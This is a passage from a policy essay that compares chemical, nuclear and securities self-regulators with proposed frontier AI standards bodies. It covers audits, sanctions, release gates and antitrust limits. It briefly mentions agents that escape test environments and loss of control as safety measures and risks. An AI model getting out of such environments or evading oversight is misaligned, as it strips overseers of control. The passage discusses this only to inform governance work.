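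Later work strengthened the finding on pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that members' plants raised their weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants between 1988 and 2001. However, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by 69%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A different statistical method put the reduction at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

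A company has its own reasons to prevent accidents, because an explosion destroys its equipment and injures its workers, but its neighbours bear most of the harm from its pollution. If this difference explains the split, a voluntary code for AI would work best on dangers that also hurt the developer, such as theft of its models or agents that damage its own systems. It would do least about harms to outsiders, such as help with biological weapons, and those harms are the main reason for having rules.

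In 1996 the association introduced reviews of each company by industry peers. In 1998 a campaign group repeated its 1992 test of members' openness and found only 25% of the plants it contacted willing and able to give information the programme required them to share. By 2002 the association had approved compulsory certification by outsiders, which began in 2005. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a spokesman defended the programme by pointing to its modernised management system and a new security programme with outside verification.

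Certification produced no measurable improvement either. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 plants. An earlier version, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), suggests that the programme's safety gains had levelled off before certification began, perhaps because non-members had caught up.

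The certifiers checked management practices, not results. Members could meet the requirement through a scheme built on ISO 14001, an international environmental standard. Duflo and colleagues list that standard among the markets where the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Adding outside auditors to a weak code therefore left both the lack of targets and the conflict of interest in place. The same lesson applies to a standards body that would certify auditors but let developers write their own thresholds.

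AI developers might find it harder than chemical companies to hide poor safety behind membership in an industry program, because they are few and well known. But King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care's failings only because federal law had required plants to report their toxic emissions since 1987. No law makes AI developers report a comparable measure of safety every year. Without such reports, a self-regulatory body could fail for a decade before any outsider could prove it.

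### The nuclear industry's inspectors

Nuclear power has the most admired self-regulator. In December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes INPO's methods and recommends it as a model for oil drilling.

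INPO inspects each nuclear site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are experts from other utilities who join for one inspection. The team spends two weeks on site and several more on preparation and review. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

Once a year, INPO's president meets the utilities' chief executives in private and reveals every plant's grade. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 must explain why on the spot. A 5 means serious operating problems and triggers a shutdown. The public never sees the grades, but INPO meets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. In explaining why INPO works, its former head James Ellis also lists insurance rates as a source of accountability.

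Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and no American plant has had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 1998 that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

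This evidence is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care because there are no non-members to compare with INPO's members. Utilities also faced stricter federal rules after Three Mile Island and had their own reasons to avoid shutdowns, which cost roughly $10 million each. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but how much is unknown.

Joseph Rees, the political scientist who wrote *Hostages of Each Other* about INPO, attributes part of INPO's success to the NRC, which he calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They add that utilities faced little competition because government regulated their markets, so sharing a safety improvement did not help a rival.

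The oil spill commission also warned against copying only the voluntary half of this arrangement. Electric utilities wrote a voluntary plan for managing coal ash, and federal regulators stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. From 2004, the SEC let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

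INPO is now having trouble recruiting new reactor companies. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in an Energy Department programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. INPO says it is in touch with most of the leading newcomers. But even a body that has held a stable group of utilities together for decades can't count on start-ups joining, and frontier AI has many more start-ups than nuclear power.

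### Whom FINRA punishes

FINRA, which polices stockbrokers under the SEC, punishes members often. InsuranceNewsNet's *FINRAs First Five Years* counts 6,291 disciplinary actions in that period. FINRA expelled 99 firms, barred 1,647 people and suspended 1,992 more. One of its largest fines was $22 million, against Goldman Sachs.

Those totals show little about how FINRA treats powerful members. *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers* (Tuch 2015) examined every FINRA disciplinary matter from January 2008 to June 2013 and found that FINRA had sanctioned "remarkably few" investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers and share sales. Judges in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, had criticised several bankers' conduct in published opinions, but none of those bankers had a FINRA disciplinary record.

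Tuch's *The Untouchables of Self-Regulation* considers several explanations for the low count, including FINRA's preference for protecting ordinary investors, its lack of expertise in mergers, its vague rules and capture by the industry. The title refers to the possibility that bankers are too powerful to touch. The Delaware opinions make it hard to believe that the count is low because bankers rarely break FINRA's rules.

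In InvestmentNews' *Critics question Finra as watchdog's caseload plunges*, by contrast, the president of a small brokerage complains that FINRA fixates on minor violations instead of major fraud. FINRA's enforcement actions reached a record 1,147 in 2015 and then fell. Critics could see the drop as weaker enforcement, but a small firm might welcome it.

A government agency would not necessarily do better than FINRA. Irwin (2012), in *Self-Regulation of the Retail Securities Markets*, notes that neither the SEC nor FINRA acted on Bernard Madoff's fraud until he confessed in 2008. Tuch himself wants to keep self-regulation and improve it, because a private body can write more detailed rules than courts or the SEC can. He also doubts that lawsuits or SEC enforcement would make up for weak self-regulation.

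FINRA's record of punishing small firms does not apply to frontier AI, which has hardly any. Nearly every member of an AI body would be as powerful as the bankers FINRA left alone, and its work would be as specialised as theirs. The body could gain the expertise FINRA lacked by hiring from its members, but that would make capture more likely. The share of known incidents at each member that led to an investigation, together with a published reason whenever the body decided not to act, would be a better measure of enforcement than the number of cases.

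### How frontier AI differs

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 companies | About 26 utilities | More than 3,000 firms | About a dozen |
| Effect of one member's disaster on the rest | Damages the industry's reputation | Could close the industry | Usually small | Uncertain |
| Rivalry between members | Strong | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
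| Measure that outsiders can check | Toxic emissions | Shutdowns and regulators' inspections | Customers' losses and court cases | Few, and mostly voluntary |
| Government agency behind the body | None enforcing the codes | NRC | SEC | None in the companies' own plan |

A small membership makes peer pressure easier. Twelve chief executives can sit in one room and hear each other's grades, as INPO's members do. But INPO also spreads lessons by posting them on a private website with the plant's name removed. That works with 66 sites, though with three members, or even twelve, everyone would guess which company had lost control of an agent. Developers would also hesitate to lend staff for inspections of their rivals, because training methods are worth much more to a competitor than a utility's maintenance schedule. The Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* raised the same worries about trade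 secrets, along with antitrust, when the commission proposed an INPO for the oil industry.

INPO also depends on a shared fear. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* traces the utilities' commitment to their recognition that any one of them could affect all the others. Germany closed its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, although no German plant had failed. The oil spill commission argued similarly about drilling that an industry's viability may depend on "its lowest-performing members", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

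Frontier AI shows some signs of this. After the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, OpenAI released its next model only to vetted partners at first. But the restrictions applied only to Anthropic, and California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. A rival's accident can bring a developer new customers as well as new regulation. Peer pressure like INPO's would therefore be weaker in AI, at least until governments showed that they would restrict every developer after one company's disaster.

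Self-regulators are hard to judge because severe accidents are rare. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would still be compatible with a yearly chance of about 26%, by the same arithmetic as for ten failed attacks on a safeguard. A standards body therefore has to measure something more frequent, and choosing the wrong measure can be dangerous. BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In the same decade, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and in 2010 the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11. Investigators found that BP had concentrated on slips and other personal injuries and neglected the procedures that prevent explosions.

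The number of harmful answers a chatbot gives might be as misleading a measure of safety as BP's injury rate. INPO tracks how well safety systems perform, which is much more closely related to the accidents it wants to prevent. The nearest equivalents for AI are counts of agents that get out of a test environment, alerts that staff dismissed and safeguards that failed in use. Developers already record many of these events, so a standards body could ask for the records immediately.

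Engineers in the older industries also knew more about what prevents a disaster. The US Navy lost a submarine to non-combat causes about every three years between 1915 and 1963. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy created a safety programme called SUBSAFE within 54 days, and it has not lost a certified submarine since. It could write strict rules that quickly because it knew what keeps water out of a hull. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how to keep a highly capable model under control, so an AI body that copied SUBSAFE's strict certificates would be basing them on guesses.

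Part of SUBSAFE would transfer to AI, though. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third office enforces the rules. A developer could separate these powers without settling any scientific question, for instance by barring the head of a product launch from overruling a safety alert. INPO also needed a few years to work out what to inspect. An AI body would have to revise its inspections much more often than every two years, since a model can be out of date within months.

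### Independent boards and pooled fees

The histories give only modest support to relying on independent board members to prevent capture, as most proposals for an AI body do. Public governors outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board, yet FINRA has left investment bankers largely alone. Stoltmann and Edwards, in *FINRA Governance Review*, criticise those governors' record of protecting the public. Stoltmann was president of a bar association for lawyers who represent investors against brokers. INPO has a better reputation than FINRA, even though its board consists mainly of utility executives.

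Independent governors are still useful, and they are more necessary in AI than in nuclear power. Utilities wanted strict inspections because they feared each other's accidents, so an industry board had less reason to weaken them. AI developers compete harder and share less of the risk. They also share an interest in looking safe. King and Lenox think this interest misdirected Responsible Care, since a trade association can protect its members by improving public perception without reducing the harm. But independent governors need staff who can inspect a developer without its permission and an agency that acts on what they find.

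Pooled fees have better evidence behind them, because they were part of the reform tested in Gujarat. But the researchers raised the money for that pool and assigned the auditors themselves, so the trial did not test a pool that the regulated companies financed or controlled. If three developers supplied most of the money for AI audits, any of them could threaten to leave, and an industry committee that assigned auditors could give its members lenient ones. The levy should be compulsory, with the amount fixed several years ahead, and an office outside the industry should assign auditors at random.

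With only a few qualified auditors, drawing a new one every year would also waste the months each team needs to learn a company's systems. A three-year assignment that neither side could end early would let the auditor use that knowledge for longer and still stop a developer from dismissing an auditor for an unwelcome finding. The developer should be able to object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, but the outside office should decide whether the objection is genuine.

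## What happens when a rule is broken: sanctions, release gates and legal limits

An honest audit changes little unless someone can act on its findings, as Gujarat's pollution board could. Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the plans for a supervised AI SRO. No such body exists yet, so the evidence consists of legal arguments and how courts have treated similar bodies.

### A model released seven days early

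Thomas's example from April starts with a model that scores above a threshold on a biological risk test. Suppose, with invented figures, that the threshold is 60% and the model scores 72% on day 1. The rules then require ten days of further tests. Red teamers defeat the model's biology filters in two hours, while the standard is 20 hours. The developer spends six days building a better filter, and the testers begin a ten-day retest on day 18. On day 20 a rival launches a strong new model. The developer releases its own model the next morning, with seven days of the retest left.

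This breach is easy to prove because the release is public, the testers' log shows an unfinished retest, and nobody has to decide whether the model is dangerous. Under Thomas's July plan, the SRO would first try to settle. The developer might agree to withdraw the model, let the testers finish and accept stricter monitoring of its next release. If the developer contested the finding, a formal hearing would follow, and it could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency, then to a federal court.

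Those appeals could take a year or more, and the model would be obsolete by then. If a suspension had to wait for the last appeal, developers would appeal and keep selling. If it took effect at once, a mistaken order could ruin a launch before anyone outside the SRO had reviewed the case. As a compromise, the SRO's staff could suspend the model immediately, but the order would lapse after three working days unless the supervising agency confirmed it. Customers could go back to the developer's previous model in the meantime.

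Thomas has given two answers about who should hold this power. In April he proposed letting the SRO suspend the model and fine the developer with the force of federal law, and letting the agency sue if the SRO did nothing. In July he expected the SRO to handle examinations and lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, while the agency kept its resources for suspensions and large fines. The harshest penalties are easier to defend in court under the July version because the government imposes them.

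The suspension should end once the model passes its retest, but the fine should stand. Otherwise a developer confident of passing could ignore the schedule for free. Suppose the early release earned an extra $15 million a day, or $105 million over the seven days. Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, would recover less than 1% of that. Fines also have to account for undetected breaches. If a developer saved $105 million by secretly skipping a test, and examiners caught one such case in four, the fine would have to exceed $420 million to make skipping unprofitable on average. That is a little under 1% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales. Anthropic's June proposal would tie civil penalties to global revenue and raise them for repeat violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

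Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each wants its rivals scrutinised, but the same motive makes them poor judges. In the example, the company that launched on day 20 would gain customers from every extra week of suspension, so its representative shouldn't vote on the appeal. A panel of only independent governors would avoid this problem. Critics of FINRA say that it has a conflict of interest when it spends the fines it collects, and that people under investigation lack protections like the Fifth Amendment right to refuse self-incriminating testimony. Thomas suggests correcting both faults. To avoid the first, an AI body could send its fines to an independent research fund.

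### Whether a failed test should block a release

On day 11 of the example, everyone knows the filters fail in two hours. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could release the model that day if it published the finding and its response. Under Hassabis's plan, it could do the same in the voluntary stage but not in the compulsory one. Dario Amodei's proposed agency could stop the release or reverse it afterwards.

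OpenAI leaves the decision to the developer partly because CAISI is new and still has to build its staff and credibility. It also wants developers to keep releasing models in steps and learning from each one, and it prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper". Developers would still face penalties for breaking their transparency and safety duties, and compliance would not give them blanket protection from lawsuits. If a company published the two-hour result and released the model anyway, the published result would be the main evidence against it.

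However, the threat of a lawsuit works poorly for the largest harms. Thomas points out that a developer could not pay for a catastrophe it caused, so it has reason to discount the risk.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential but can kill many people if their makers are careless. Anthropic had earlier backed only disclosure laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and an early law might have required pointless tests. Amodei says the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview showed that the risks had arrived. He would limit the power to block models to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The law would need safeguards against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

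Under Amodei's plan, private organisations could run the tests if the government authorised and inspected them. Unlike in OpenAI's plan, a bad result would have legal force.

Hassabis would let the tests control releases only after a trial. He argues for "cautious optimism" because even experts disagree about where the technology is heading. Holding the trial first limits the harm from bad tests, which do much more damage once they control releases.

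Suppose developers submit 50 models in a year, five of them dangerous, and the test catches 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. A release gate would then stop four dangerous models and four or five safe ones, and let one dangerous model through. If the test wrongly failed only 2% of safe models, the gate would stop about one safe model. Nobody has measured these error rates for frontier tests. A voluntary stage could begin to measure them by including models with deliberately weakened safeguards and counting how many the testers caught. But if the stage had no end date, developers could always argue that the tests weren't ready. A statute could set a date for making the tests compulsory unless the agency showed that they were too inaccurate.

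David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, opposes release gates altogether. He compares Amodei's plan to a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks also argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. A threshold that covered only the most capable models would answer most of this objection.

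Other critics think a gate would do too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports compulsory tests and audits but doubts they would constrain companies much. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for California's law and kept a separate one for its real decisions, and he expects companies to satisfy any reporting rule on paper if they choose to. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

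Both companies moved towards firmer limits at the end of November. The law proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) would also set speed limits on AI that improves itself, and might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. Those limits concern how capable a model may become, so they do not settle who decides when a particular release fails a test.

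The government can already stop some releases without a licensing law, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. But export controls are a crude release gate because they depend on who uses a model. The June order covered only access by foreign nationals, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), but in practice it took both models off the market. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would create regular powers, including evaluation before release and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but Tam notes in *United States* that none has become law.

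### Why a private body needs a government behind it

The private nondelegation doctrine stops a private body from imposing such a decision on unwilling companies by itself. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry's producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest. An AI law that let a dozen developers write binding rules for other developers would have the same flaw.

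Approval by a supervising agency solves the problem, but Thomas says some courts also seem to require that the agency be able to rewrite the rules. An administration with a political aim could then use that power to dictate rules to the industry. Thomas would restrict the agency's edits to subjects listed in the statute, require public comment and written reasons, and let courts settle disputes.

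The doctrine also applies to penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. An AI body that suspended a model on its own authority would invite the same challenge, which is another reason for the agency to confirm the order within days. Smaller penalties, such as extra tests, would be easier to defend because the agency could reverse them before they did much harm.

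Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, raises a more radical objection. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets out how officials who wield executive power must be appointed, for instance by presidential nomination and Senate confirmation, but FINRA's examiners and rule-writers enforce federal law without any such appointment. The foundation made this argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

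If courts accepted Morgan's argument, Congress might have to let the agency's head appoint the AI body's senior officials. That would undo much of what Thomas hopes to gain from an SRO, because Thomas relies on a private board that the president can't dismiss to keep enforcement out of politics. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Courts have accepted securities SROs for decades, so adopting Morgan's argument would overturn a great deal of settled practice. But a developer facing a suspension would raise it, and even a losing claim could delay the suspension. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping an agency's order in force while the courts considered the challenge.

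### When a safety rule looks like collusion

A body that companies join by choice avoids the nondelegation problem, since its rules bind only those who accept them. It faces a greater risk from antitrust law, because its rules are agreements between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of them under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements between rivals to limit output, without considering the justification.

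*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies antitrust law to a coordinated pause in AI development. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal pact that stops everyone when one model fails a test could count as a naked limit on output. A version in which each company contracts separately with a common auditor is easier to defend, although one firm's failure still holds back other firms' products. The features that would make a pause work, such as notifying rivals, checking compliance and punishing cheats, would also prove an agreement in court.

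A safety rationale may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that courts might be more lenient with AI because its risks could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. A general counsel would still have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages.

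By this reasoning, the minimum testing period is the most open to legal challenge of Thomas's five obligations, because rivals would be agreeing on when their products may reach the market. The table treats all five as voluntary rules and ranks them by judgment, since no court has ruled on any of them.

| Obligation | What rivals would agree on | Antitrust exposure | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
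| Minimum testing period | When each may release a model | Highest | It resembles a limit on output and removes competition to be first |
| Safety spending floor | How each divides its budget | High | Rivals normally decide separately how much to invest, and a floor could burden smaller firms |
| Third-party audit | Who may check them, and how | Moderate | Members could deny accreditation or certification to a competitor |
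| Red teaming | How to test safeguards | Low, unless a failure delays release | Members could choose tests that favour their own models |
| Public safety protocols | What each must publish | Lowest | Publishing release plans could help rivals coordinate |

Supporters of a 30-day testing period can reply that it need not reduce the number of models a company releases, so a court might see it as a quality standard. Such standards are common, and the rule would leave price, features and research open to competition. But customers would get every new model a month later, and no member could win business by testing faster. A rule that set hours of testing instead of days would be legally safer, because an efficient company could still finish first.

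On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development when their leaders publicly endorsed *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Amodei (2026). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object to a collective decision, which they say lowers the value of what they pay for. Public statements of support are weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed rulebook would be, so a standards body with a compulsory testing period would give future plaintiffs a stronger case.

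The companies differ on how much protection they need. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. The FTC chairman used "moat-digging" to describe regulation combined with such an exemption, which could protect the largest firms from competition.

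Other officials think existing antitrust law already allows enough cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Companies could probably share details of jailbreaks, incidents and software flaws on the same basis. Agreements on release timing, training investment and the pace of development come much closer to breaking the law. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and several wanted official guidance instead. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

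Guidance from the Justice Department gives companies limited assurance. The department will tell a company in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, and it relaunched the programme that does this in July. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). Such letters also don't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing, though courts may find official guidance persuasive.

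A standards body would have to be careful with its members' information even if it never coordinated a delay. In July a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino-hotels had fixed room rates through shared software, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The hotels had allegedly given the software current, private data on prices and occupancy. Plaintiffs could make a similar argument if developers sent their release dates and research budgets to a common body that passed them on to other members. Independent staff should therefore keep each company's figures confidential and publish only totals or delayed figures.

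A statute would remove most of the antitrust risk, because a company that obeys a legal duty isn't conspiring with its rivals. FINRA has that protection, but the planned Standards Authority would not have it. Felstead wants Congress to draw any protection narrowly, so that companies can't use it to cover ordinary collusion.

### What a body could enforce without a statute

A voluntary body can still bind its members by contract. For example, each member could deposit $200 million and agree to forfeit half if it releases a model before its tests are complete. Losing that money would be a more credible threat than public criticism, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss it causes. A standards body would struggle to show that an early launch had cost it $100 million. The contract should also prevent members from resigning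 just before a launch to avoid the rules, for instance by requiring a year's notice and keeping the rules in force for models already under test.

The body could also expel a member or withdraw its certificate. That hurts only if customers care, and the chemical industry's association rarely used this power. The federal government could strengthen these penalties through its purchasing. Thomas proposes that the executive branch buy only from developers that follow standards approved by CAISI. This policy needs no new law, and it would matter most to companies with large government contracts and least to those that sell mainly to consumers. Private customers could ask for the same certificate, but each should decide alone. If the big cloud companies agreed to refuse an uncertified model, its developer could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

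Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government organise industry for national defence. The government could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect them from antitrust suits over what they did under it. The Act requires the attorney general to find, after consulting the FTC's chairman, that no less restrictive arrangement would serve the purpose. The present chairman's doubts about exemptions could make that finding difficult. Members would also be free to quit the agreement.

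Ordinary law would provide some enforcement in the meantime. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the White House's AI task force is studying how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A voluntary body could begin with shared tests, incident reports and auditor standards, and leave release delays to Congress. But its only response to the developer that launched on day 21 would then be to tell the public what the developer had done.

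### Foreign and open models

Mandatory membership wouldn't reach every model on sale in the United States. Thomas would keep foreign developers out of the SRO because their staff couldn't get the security clearances that sensitive cyber and biological tests require, and because Congress wouldn't let Chinese firms vote on American rules. His rules would instead bind the American companies that host or use foreign models.

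Suspension works against a hosted model, which the cloud provider can turn off, but not against an open one. If the developer in the example had published the model's parameters on day 21, copies would have spread before the SRO's staff could issue an order. The only penalty left would be a fine, and only if an American court could enforce it against the developer.

A foreign developer that releases its model for free may have no American business to fine. Thomas's register of approved open models is meant for such cases. The public would pay for the tests, but anyone who wanted an unlisted model reconsidered after it was fixed would pay for the retest. A business deploying a listed model would attest, under penalty, that it had not trained the model further to weaken its safeguards or increase its dangerous abilities.

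A hospital that downloads a listed Chinese model and trains it on its own records will probably comply, because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect. But it might weaken the safeguards by accident, and an attestation about its purpose wouldn't reveal that. Requiring a short standard test after further training would catch more of these cases, but it would also impose the burden on small custom models that worries Sacks. The rule could limit the test to versions of models that were originally near the frontier.

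Thomas argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. But for cyberattacks and biological weapons, the main danger may be a private person who downloads an unlisted model to a home computer. The only stronger protection is for the model's home country to test it before release. Google's white paper envisions countries testing their own companies' models and recognising each other's approvals, which Thomas sees as the lasting solution. Altman's version, as Axios describes it, is an American-led forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency that would certify countries and companies, and offer access to frontier models and markets in return for compliance. That offer would be worth less to a country whose own developers had nearly caught up.
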